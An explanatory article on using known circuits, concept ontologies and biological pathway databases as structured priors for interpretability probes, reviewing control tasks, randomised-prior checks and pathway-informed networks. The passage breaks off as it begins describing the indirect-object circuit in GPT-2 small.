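# Known circuits and concept ontologies as structured priors for interpretability probes

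## Probes, circuits, ontologies and what a structured prior does

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network computes internally and how that computation produces its outputs. Training produces a long list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers take labels from other sources, such as a diagram from an earlier study showing how a network performs one task, a dictionary that lists "corgi" under "dog", or a database of which genes act together. A structured prior is outside knowledge of this kind that limits or biases which explanations a method can return.

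*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and work out what each part does, from concept-based interpretability, in which they start from a list of concepts and look for parts that match. Dictionaries and databases are useful for the concept-based approach, while reverse engineering produces circuit diagrams that later studies can take as given. Either kind of prior can mislead. For example, a small transformer that learned modular addition used Fourier transforms rather than carrying digits as a person would, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A prior based on school arithmetic would have led them to look for parts the network did not have.

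### Activations, probes and features

For each input, a layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, its activation h. In a language model h has a few thousand entries for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from h while leaving the network itself alone. For a yes-or-no property the linear probe computes a probability

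p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

and training chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise the logistic loss over n labelled examples:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

Here y is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, so the loss approaches zero as the probe becomes confident in the correct label.

A probe with high accuracy shows that the property is decodable from h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this does not show the network uses the property, because the information may be left over from earlier processing and not read by any later layer. One test, amnesic probing, deletes the probe's direction w from the activation by computing h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, then checks whether the network's output gets worse. A worse output shows that the deleted information mattered, but an output that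 does not get worse is ambiguous because the network may hold a second copy.

Single entries of h, the neurons, would be the obvious things to put names on, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features: directions or units in activation space that respond to one identifiable property of the input. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds h from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. An encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the matching directions to give a reconstruction ĥ. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, trained the SAE on the loss

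‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁.

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the feature strengths, and α sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to reconstruction accuracy.

This loss can cause absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of its specific cases. That matters for anyone who brings a concept hierarchy. Suppose the activation for "corgi" is the sum of a dog direction and a corgi direction, at right angles and each of length 1. If both features fire, their strengths add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with strength 1.41. Training favors the single feature because it gives a lower loss, and the general dog feature then doesn't fire on corgis. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that fails to fire on the word "short" because a feature for that one word has taken over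 part of its direction.

### Circuits and the interventions that find them

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. It describes how the network gets from input to output, while features describe what the network represents at one place. The components may be attention heads, which move information between tokens, or MLP blocks, which transform information at each token, or SAE features.

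Researchers find circuits by intervention, which means changing an activation inside the network and observing the effect on the output. In activation patching they run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record a score M, say how far the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". They then run it again with the activation of some components S replaced by the activation from a prompt about the Colosseum. The importance of S is the drop in the score:

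s(S) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced).

Path patching does the same for a single connection between two components. The automated method ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and pruning those whose effect is below a threshold. This takes a forward pass per connection, so edge attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, though less exactly.

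Researchers then judge the circuit by whether the behaviour suffers when they disable it, and whether the behaviour survives when they disable everything else. In the cases that follow, faithfulness means the second property. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. A circuit used as a prior is therefore likely to leave something out.

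### Ontologies and the five places a prior can enter

An ontology is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, such as "is a" or "part of". An ontology whose relations run from general to specific is a concept hierarchy. The standard example is WordNet, a database of English word meanings, which records that a corgi is a dog and a dog is a canine. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by labelled relations, such as Paris, "capital of", France. The Gene Ontology, which biologists maintain to describe what gene products do, can serve as either. A computer can represent all of these as a graph G, which consists of a set of nodes and a table of which pairs have an edge. A circuit is also a graph, so the same methods can use both kinds of knowledge.

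The simplest way to use G is as a mask that limits which components a probe can read. The researcher gives the probe the activations of the components in a known circuit and fixes the probe's weights on all other components at zero.

A softer version adds a penalty to the loss. Training then minimises

L(w) + λΩ(w; G),

where Ω grows as the weights depart from the outside structure and λ sets how much that costs. If Ω adds up the absolute weights outside the circuit, a very large λ gives the mask back, while a small one lets an outside component in when it improves the fit enough. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, used a penalty of this shape on attributions (numbers for how much each input contributed to a prediction) where others penalise weights. For gene data their penalty is the sum, over pairs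 of related genes, of Wᵢⱼ(φᵢ − φⱼ)², with φ the average attribution of a gene and W the strength of the link. Two genes with link strength 1 and attributions 0.9 and 0.1 add 0.64 to the penalty; at 0.5 each they add nothing. The word "prior" is meant literally here, since the penalty corresponds to the logarithm of a prior probability over explanations.

With labelled slots, the researcher names some units of an SAE before training, for example calling unit 12 "dog", and adds a loss term that rises whenever unit 12 is inactive on text about dogs. With fixed wiring, G determines which connections exist. A unit that represents a biological pathway receives input only from the genes in that pathway, so its name is set before training.

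The last use of a structured prior is to supply a fixed vocabulary for explanations, which changes neither the network nor the probe. The method takes the inputs that activate a neuron and returns the ontology entry that fits them best. If the right concept is missing from the ontology, the user gets the nearest wrong one. This can easily happen, because a network may have reusable concepts that people have no word for.

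These forms of prior affect accuracy differently. A fixed vocabulary applied after training cannot change it, because the predictions never pass through the names. A mask or a penalty cannot bring training loss below the lowest value the probe could reach without it. Either may raise accuracy on new data by keeping the probe from fitting noise, but a meaningless restriction of the same size might work equally well. A prior can reduce accuracy too. Erion and colleagues also tried a penalty that encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions. On the image set CIFAR-10, it made attribution maps smoother and the model more resistant to added noise, but test accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85. They had chosen λ on the condition that accuracy stay within 10% of the unpenalised model's.

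### Why accuracy cannot certify a prior

A small example shows the difficulty. A probe takes two binary features, A and B. In 50 of its 100 training examples, the label and both features are 1, and in the other 50 all three are 0. The probe has weights (u, v) and computes p = σ(10(uA + vB) − 5). A prior that admits only A adds 0.1|v| to the loss, and a scrambled prior that admits only B adds 0.1|u|.

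| Weights (u, v) | Training accuracy | Loss without prior | Loss with prior "only A" | Loss with prior "only B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.1067 |
| (0, 1) | 100% | 0.0067 | 0.1067 | 0.0067 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 0.0067 | 0.0567 | 0.0567 |

Without a prior, the three probes have the same accuracy and exactly the same loss. Standard regularisation does not help much in choosing between them. A penalty on squared weights favours the mixture (0.5, 0.5), which uses both features, and a penalty on absolute weights is equal for all three. The prior "only A" selects a single probe and gives a clean explanation, "the label is A", with no loss of accuracy. The prior "only B" gives an equally clean explanation in terms of B, also with no loss of accuracy.

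In Bayesian terms, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by how much better one of them fits. Here the two fit equally well, so the multiplier is 1 and the researcher's confidence in A is the same as it was before seeing the data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, uses the term non-identifiability for the general problem that several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well. The paper does not object to restricting the admissible explanations, and recommends it where many predictive models fit the same data. But it requires readers to treat the restriction as an assumption, not a finding. Preferring simpler explanations does not remove this requirement, because A and B are equally simple.

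Intervening on the network separates the two probes. Suppose the network uses only A and outputs 0.993 whenever A is 1. On a positive example, setting only A to 0 drops the output to 0.007, while setting only B to 0 leaves it unchanged. New examples in which A and B differ would also separate the probes, but they would show which feature is associated with the label in the world, and the network may rely on the other one.

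### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers found this problem in plain probes before anyone raised it about priors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before the spread of transformers, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The probes reached about 97% accuracy. That could mean that ELMo represents parts of speech, or that the probes recognised individual words and learned the tag for each.

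Their remedy was the control task. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a random tag, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and used it wherever that word occurred. "Dog" might come out as a conjunction, always. ELMo's training cannot have prepared it for such labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

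| Part-of-speech probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These four probes have similar accuracy. The control task shows that the larger nonlinear probe could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Restricting a probe's capacity made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy.

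A linear probe has higher tagging accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is higher on the first layer because a probe can recognise individual words more easily there. A probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, almost the accuracy of the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

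Some papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a control but objects that this one no longer resembles language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has one tag, so the ideal control probe is a lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That would have made it the least selective method tested, but the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the premise that a representation cannot encode a random labelling. Instead of subtracting control accuracy from real accuracy, Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations,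 which counts the probe's complexity along with its errors.

The objections are about how to build the control, and the remedy is to scramble only the relation under test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch it into another run. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To check for this, one control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the shuffled control, so position alone cannot explain their scores. Their selectivity against that control averaged 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, where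 AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

### Five checks for a prior

By the same reasoning, a structured prior needs a randomised-prior control, which repeats the experiment with G scrambled but its size and sparsity unchanged. For a circuit, this means using an equal number of randomly chosen components, and for a hierarchy, it can mean keeping the tree but shuffling the concept names. The relevant quantity is the score with the real G minus the average score with scrambled versions, which is zero in the A/B example. Researchers who build biological pathways into networks have run this comparison with randomised pathways. If the real prior beats all N scrambled versions, the p-value is 1/(N + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. Beating them shows that the prior's content carries information about the task, but not that the network is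 organised that way.

In SAE research, such controls have scored nearly as well as the method being tested. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines in which they held some parts at or near random values, using activations from two language models. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour. One baseline still leaves room to learn, since it lets each direction move until its cosine similarity with the starting point falls to 0.8. Even so, a prior that raises an SAE's interpretability score by 0.02 or 0.03 has improved it by about as much as training the random parts did.

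The second check is to train the probe on shuffled labels, which shows whether it can fit arbitrary labels. A related check is to randomise the network's weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a simple probe read the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences from a language model with random weights, and it did better than expected for a network that had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised models often had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models.

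Repeating a run with different random seeds tests whether the explanation stays the same. With SAEs it often changes. Barez and colleagues report that fewer than half of the features may reappear when only the seed changes, although frequent and semantically clear features tend to be more stable. Circuit maps can also shift with small choices in the analysis, and a probe that uses such a map as its prior inherits the instability.

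Interventions test whether the network uses what is described in the explanation, as in the A/B example. A change in the output is clearer evidence than no change, because large networks often have several routes to the same behaviour, and one can make up for the loss of another.

The fifth check is to run the method on a network or data set whose mechanism the researcher already knows, so the results can be compared with the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were far more frequent than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all from the most frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, so how well a method scores can depend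 a lot on how closely the artificial case resembles the real one.

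## Biological pathways and wiring diagrams built into networks

The most thorough tests of structured priors come from biology. Gene datasets often have thousands of genes per sample but only a few hundred patients, so an unconstrained network can easily fit noise. Biologists have published work on which genes act together for decades, and databases such as Reactome and KEGG sort this work into pathways, sets of genes or proteins that jointly carry out a process such as DNA repair. A pathway-informed network takes its connections from such a database.

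Here the prior shapes the network itself during training, but the mask and the randomised-prior control work as they do for probes.

### From a pathway database to named units

Let M be a table with a row for each gene and a column for each pathway, where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if gene i belongs to pathway j and 0 if it doesn't. If xᵢ is the measured activity of gene i, the unit for pathway j computes

uⱼ = f( Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ + bⱼ ),

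where f is a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid σ. An ordinary layer has the same formula without M. Where Mᵢⱼ is 0, the weight Wᵢⱼ has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and training cannot revive the connection. Suppose "DNA repair" contains genes 1 and 2, and "cell death" contains genes 2 and 3. Four of the six possible weights survive, and a change in gene 3 cannot reach the DNA repair unit at all. Further masks can connect these units to broader pathways, layer by layer.

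Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, trace the approach to 2017 and 2018. Its best-known early example is DCell, which predicts the growth of yeast cells from their genes. DCell's units are terms from the Gene Ontology, which researchers have since used to constrain SAE features as well. P-NET (2021) stacks Reactome pathways to predict from a patient's mutations whether a prostate cancer is primary or metastatic. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, built networks in which each hidden unit is a single protein or gene and each connection is a regulatory relationship recorded in a database.

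In all of these networks, a unit's name reliably indicates only where its input comes from. The DNA repair unit receives input from DNA repair genes, but the loss does not require its activation to track how much DNA repair is occurring. Most of the problems arise after training, when researchers score each unit's importance and take a high score for a pathway to mean that the pathway matters for the disease.

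### Importance that comes from position

Fortelny and Bock's main test case was the T cell receptor, the molecule an immune cell uses to detect its target. They took the shortest paths in a signalling database from the receptor to the transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) and added the genes these control. They then reversed the direction of the paths, so that the network takes gene activity as input and predicts whether someone has stimulated the cell's receptor. The network reached a median AUROC of 0.984 on 1,735 cells. Ordinary networks with the same number of units reached between 0.948 and 0.985, depending on depth, and the best of them had 151 times as many connections, so the biological wiring did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

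To score a hidden unit, Fortelny and Bock nudged its activation a up and down by ε = 0.001 and measured the change in the predicted probability p:

node weight = | p(a + ε) − p(a − ε) | / 2ε.

In simulations, these weights were unreliable when two units carried the same information. The two units' weights had a correlation of −0.79 across retrainings, because whichever unit gained an early advantage ended up with most of the weight. Randomly switching off units during training (dropout) forces the network to use both, and raised the correlation to 0.99. On the T cell data, 10% dropout raised the median correlation between the node weights of different retrainings from 0.737 to 0.912, while AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.982.

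Dropout does not help with the other problem, which is that biological networks have hubs. In another simulation, unit A received signals from two units below it and unit B from eight. Every input predicted the label equally well, but B got the higher weight. If each lower unit passes on an equal share of the signal, B carries four times as much as A, whatever the data are about.

To correct for the effect of wiring on node weights, Fortelny and Bock trained the same network again on control inputs, artificial data in which every gene is equally informative. Any differences between node weights must then come from the wiring. Comparing the weights from real data with those from control inputs gives a differential node weight, which measures how much more a unit matters than its position would predict. On the T cell data, the units that stood out included the NF-κB complex and the enzyme MAPK14,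 both known to take part in T cell signalling. However, the correction misses units that matter if the wiring alone would make them look important. ZAP70, a protein next to the receptor at the top of the network, had the highest possible weight on both real and control data, so it dropped out of the results.

Fortelny and Bock also shuffled the network by swapping the targets of pairs of connections, so that P→Q and R→S became P→S and R→Q. They made one swap for every connection in the network. Each protein kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but got new partners. The shuffled networks generally predicted stimulation less accurately than the real one, which is evidence that the real connections carry information about the task.

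Without the correction for position, the top-ranked units of the shuffled networks contained about as many known T cell regulators as those of the real network. This was true even of shuffled networks trained only on the artificial control inputs. Fortelny and Bock concluded that shuffling edges does not remove all the biological structure. A shuffled network contains the same proteins, which the researchers had selected for lying on short paths from the T cell receptor, and the highly connected proteins remain highly connected. If well-studied proteins have many recorded connections and also fill the lists of known regulators, a ranking by connectivity will recover those regulators regardless of the data.

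With differential node weights, the real network was among those with the most known regulators, and the shuffled networks that matched it were unusually similar to it. These results favour the real wiring, but not by a wide margin.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, then checked whether P-NET had the same problems. P-NET has 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in six layers, and it was trained on data from 1,013 patients. Its published ranking comes from one random seed. They retrained it with 50 others and got about the same predictive performance each time. Many importance scores hardly changed, but a substantial number varied. In layers 5 and 6, the published network's top unit ranked only second across the retrainings. DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was far less stable. Correlations between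 the importance scores of its retrainings ranged from −0.98 to 0.98.

They next gave P-NET deterministic inputs, marking all genes as mutated and amplified in every metastatic sample and as normal in every other sample, so each gene predicted the label perfectly. AUROC was close to 1, but some units still scored much higher than others, consistently across retrainings. On the real data, the top units scored well above this background, but many lower-ranked units scored no higher than the background.

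Shuffling the labels tests the opposite extreme, in which there is nothing to learn. AUROC on new patients fell to about 0.5, as expected, but the importance scores were again consistent across seeds and about as large as those from real labels. Their correlation with the real-label scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the scores from deterministic inputs. So P-NET gives a reproducible ranking of genes and pathways even when it has learned nothing that generalises. Retraining with new seeds can expose an unstable explanation, but agreement between seeds is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

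The scores correlated with two measures of a unit's position in the network. Reachability is the number of units whose signals can reach a given unit, and betweenness is the number of shortest paths that run through it. P-NET already adjusts its scores for the number of direct neighbours, but this isn't enough, because a unit with a single neighbour below it may still receive signals from hundreds of genes through that neighbour.

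Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore subtracted the shuffled-label score from the real one. The gene for the androgen receptor, which is central to prostate cancer, kept a high positive score. The score for TP53, a gene involved in so many processes that it appears in many kinds of gene analyses, became negative. A high raw score for TP53 in this network is therefore no evidence for or against its relevance to prostate cancer.

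A further test applied P-NET to four cancers. The raw importance scores for any two cancers correlated at between 0.55 and 0.83, which is suspiciously high for explanations that are supposed to be specific to a disease. After the subtraction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Some of that drop may be noise, since the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either one, but averaging over 51 networks should have kept this effect small. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-inspired models and found only one whose developers had trained it in replicates and only one whose developers had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels.

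### Random pathways in place of real ones

Varying seeds, using control inputs and shuffling labels all leave the pathways unchanged. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) scrambled the pathways, and did so in more models than anyone before them. They reviewed 20 models and tested 15. One passage of the paper describes all 20 as having public code, but according to the methods section, the team could not run five of them because two lacked code and three lacked usable data.

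Their randomisation keeps the number of genes in each pathway but draws the genes at random. PASNet, for example, which predicts whether a patient will survive for a long or a short time, has 4,359 genes and 574 pathways, so about 2.5 million connections are possible. The real mask keeps 28,171 of them, or 1.1%, and the random mask keeps the same number. However, the random mask does not preserve the number of pathways per gene. In the real mask, the median gene belongs to 4 pathways and the average gene to 6.5, because a few hub genes belong to very many. Drawing genes at random evens out these counts and removes the hubs. This disrupts the network more than Fortelny and Bock's edge swapping does, so real pathways should outperform it more easily.

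For each model, Caranzano and colleagues trained and tested both versions on the same 20 random splits of the data, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The randomised version used the settings that suited the real one, which if anything favours the real pathways. In the table, the C-index is the chance that a model puts two patients' survival times in the right order, and R² is the share of variance explained. Three models also use links between pathways, so they can be randomised in more than one way. For these, the last column gives the lowest and highest results.

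| Model | Task | Score | Real pathways | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUROC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| Cox-PASNet | Survival time | C-index | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| MiNet | Survival time | C-index | 0.650 | 0.652 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MultiScaleNN | Disease and gene associations | Accuracy | 0.660 | 0.659 |
| P-NET | Cancer state | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
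| PathCNN | Long or short survival | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.746 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUROC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| BINN | Patient phenotype | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937–0.958 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| AutoSurv | Survival time | C-index | 0.734 | 0.732 |
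| GraphPath | Cancer status | Accuracy | 0.867 | 0.878 |
| Pathformer | Diagnosis or prognosis | F1 | 0.609 | 0.587–0.614 |

The real pathways did not significantly outperform randomised ones in any of the 15 models. In three of them (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN), the randomised version was significantly better.

Each comparison in the table used a single random draw of the pathways, which could have been a lucky one. Caranzano and colleagues therefore made 30 further randomisations for the five models that were quick enough to train (PINNet, BINN, DeepKEGG, PathCNN and PASNet) and ran each 20 times. The original draws were typical. But MPVNN and PathDNN were not among the five, and DeepKEGG's extra runs used data on liver cancer, while most of its advantage came from bladder cancer (0.973 against 0.951). MPVNN's average also combines large differences in opposite directions: the randomised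 version scored 0.746 against 0.651 on colorectal cancer, but 0.598 against 0.710 on liver cancer. There is strong evidence that random pathways do about as well as real ones, but little that they do better. In 11 of the 15 models, the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 or more, so the tests may have missed a benefit of around 0.01.

Real pathways might still help by setting the right number of connections, even if the specific connections don't matter. Caranzano and colleagues tested this on the same five models by randomly removing between 60% and 99% of connections. Real pathways usually remove 97–99%. In BINN and DeepKEGG, the best random level performed significantly better than the level the pathways impose, and the other three models showed no significant difference. The levels were compared on the test data, which tends to overstate the performance of the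 best one. But nothing in the results suggests that real pathways provide the ideal sparsity, and the researchers recommend tuning it like any other setting.

They also asked whether the correct pathways lead to better explanations, and found little sign of it:

- In PINNet, genes with a known link to Alzheimer's disease had significantly higher importance than other genes in both versions (p < 0.001).
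- Among DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, 21 were known to be tumour-related with real pathways and 20 with random ones.
- The importance rankings from the real and randomised versions had a correlation of 0.4 in PASNet and 0.56 in BINN.

The two correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how well two retrainings of the same network agree, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny's results suggest that this can vary a lot. A more basic limitation is that all four comparisons rank input features, mostly genes, which can be done for any network. Pathway networks are supposed to rank pathways as well, and a randomised version can't do this meaningfully because its "DNA repair" unit contains random genes. Caranzano and colleagues left PathCNN out of the comparison for this reason, since its explanations pick out whole pathways. So real pathways do not help a network find the relevant genes,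 but the comparisons don't test whether its pathway rankings are right, and P-NET's behaviour on shuffled labels gives some reason to doubt them.

Caranzano and colleagues removed the most predictive features step by step, and the two versions performed similarly throughout. This suggests that the pathways' lack of contribution isn't just due to a few highly predictive genes making the task too easy.

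### Cases where the right connections helped

Other studies have found a benefit. Kontolati and colleagues cite work by Pedersen and others in which randomising the biological connections clearly reduced performance. The most direct counterexample comes from *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* (Evans, Mills and colleagues, 2024), which describes a network that predicts how a drug changes gene activity in a cell. Each protein and RNA molecule in it is a small neural network that receives a signal along each incoming connection and computes one for each outgoing connection. Repeating this over several layers lets the drug's effect spread from the proteins bound by the drug to the genes those proteins influence.

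Evans and colleagues tested on held-out combinations of drug and cell line, although each drug and each cell line also appeared in training with other partners. Across three experiments with different sets of pathways, the correlation between predicted and actual gene activity was on average 24% higher with the correct graph than with a random one (95% confidence interval 11.4% to 40.1%). Even with a random graph, the method beat three standard kinds of graph neural network, so part of its success does not come from the biology.

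Their randomisation keeps the total number of connections but not the number each molecule has. A drug's signal may therefore reach a different number of genes in the random graph than in the real one, regardless of which interactions are true, and this could explain some of the 24%. The comparison may also understate the value of the real graph, because the random graph contains the same molecules and that choice of molecules may still help. As Evans and colleagues point out, their control tests only the interactions.

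Kontolati and colleagues predict the flowering time of maize from its DNA. They derived their mask from measurements rather than a pathway database. A regression picked out about 1,000 genes whose activity predicts flowering, and each gene's unit received only the DNA markers statistically associated with that gene's activity. With 20% of 693 maize lines for training, the network ranked the remaining lines better than the standard linear method in most comparisons (p = 2.23 × 10⁻⁶ overall). But the linear method used only the DNA, while the mask also contained information from measured gene activity. Without a randomised mask for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the right connections.

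The second experiment by Kontolati and colleagues is more informative about explanations because they knew the mechanism. They simulated the branching of a plant shoot with equations in which 1,600 genes act through three hormones and sugar. The network's connections specified which genes affect which of the four substances, but not how strongly. With fewer than 1,600 training examples, it made smaller errors than both a linear model and a fully connected network. With more data, the fully connected network caught up. They then compared the activation of each named unit with the true amount of its substance, which was never given to the network. Ignoring the sign, which varied between random seeds, the correlations were 0.93 for sugar, 0.88 for auxin and 0.87 for cytokinins, but only 0.15 for strigolactones. The strigolactone unit had the right name and was connected to the right genes, but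 strigolactones had little effect on branching in the simulation, so representing them accurately would have done little to improve the network's predictions.

The clearest case of a wiring diagram helping comes from a simulated zebrafish. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulation of a larval fish that turns and swims in response to moving patterns, so they knew every connection in its visual circuit. The task was to predict the activity of 36 neural units over the next 256 milliseconds from their current activity and the visual input. A language model wrote candidate models as code, and a search procedure kept improving the ones with the smallest errors. The researchers used three visual patterns for training and ordinary testing, and kept a fourth to test the models under new conditions.

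When the search was not given the wiring, it found a model whose average error on the familiar patterns was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods. Its error rose sharply on the fourth pattern. To see what the model had learned, Lueckmann and colleagues computed how much a small change in each unit affects every other unit one step later, which gives a table of effective connections. The model had mostly missed the connections from one group of visual neurons to the next and relied instead on connections within the second group that do not exist in the simulated fish.

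They then repeated the search with hints about which connections exist, how the groups of neurons follow one another and what role the inputs play. The hints did not include the strength of any connection or whether it excites or inhibits. The best model from this search did far better on the fourth pattern, where its error over longer periods was less than a tenth of that of the standard methods. Its effective connections were more than 30 times closer to the truth than those of the unconstrained model. Part of that improvement follows from the prior, since a model that matches the wiring diagram has zeros where neurons are not connected. The model's pattern of excitation and inhibition was also correct, which does not follow from the prior.

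This study compares a correct wiring diagram with no diagram, but not with a scrambled one. The model also received several hints at once, so the list of connections may not fully explain the result. Still, a random mask would have removed some of the connections that produce the fish's behaviour, and it is hard to see how a model could then recover their signs.

In the same study, Lueckmann and colleagues withheld the visual input from the true circuit. Its activity decayed to rest, and its predictions were worse than those of a baseline that assumed activity would stay at its average. A researcher who had only the recordings and judged models by accuracy alone would have rejected the correct one.

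### What separates the successes from the failures

One difference between these studies is the accuracy of the prior. For the zebrafish and the simulated shoot, the researchers took the connections from the same system that generated the data. Pathway databases are much less accurate because they omit many genes and describe pathways as fixed, although pathways change with the state of the cell and the disease. Caranzano and colleagues suggest both flaws as reasons for their results. But these flaws cannot be the whole explanation, because Evans and colleagues and Fortelny and Bock also used public databases, and the real connections outperformed scrambled ones in their experiments.

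The tasks also differ. Most of the models that Caranzano and colleagues tested predict a single outcome per patient from thousands of genes, many of which carry overlapping information. If 5% of genes are informative about survival, a random set of 49 genes, the average size of a pathway in PASNet, has a 92% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁹), and PASNet has 574 such sets. A network is therefore very likely to find the signal, whichever genes go into which pathway. PINNet can even bypass its pathways, because it has a parallel branch that receives every gene. The drug network has to predict the activity of many genes at once, and a drug's effect can reach them only along the connections in the graph, so a wrong connection is more likely to harm its predictions. The T cell network predicts only one outcome, but it also cannot bypass its wiring, and most of its hidden units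 can receive signals from only a small fraction of the genes.

Caranzano and colleagues split each data set at random, so the test patients resembled the training patients. In the zebrafish study, the unconstrained model did very well on that kind of test, and its false connections did harm only when the visual pattern changed. The pathway results therefore don't show whether real pathways would help with patients from a different hospital or with a different cancer. They might also hurt. When Kontolati and colleagues left out one of the main maize breeding groups during training, their network still predicted that group well. But on sweet corn and tropical maize, whose genes work together differently, it appeared to overfit to the patterns of the larger groups.

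No study here combines the two most demanding tests, a scrambled prior and new conditions. The zebrafish simulator would be a good place to try both. Researchers could run a search using a wiring diagram with the same number of connections in the wrong places, then test the best model on the fourth visual pattern.

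## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 as a template for features

A language model trained on ordinary text comes with no wiring diagram, unlike the simulated zebrafish of Lueckmann and colleagues, so researchers have to work one out by experiment before using it as a prior. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Researchers have since used their map as a template for deciding which features a good dictionary should contain.

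### The task and the heads that perform it

The task is to supply the next word after a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John, whose name appears twice. GPT-2 small gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the usual measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John (e^3.56), and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

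An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the current token, with key vectors from that token and earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value vector the head copies into its output. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits by path patching, with replacement activations from sentences that contained three unrelated names. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes do the main work:

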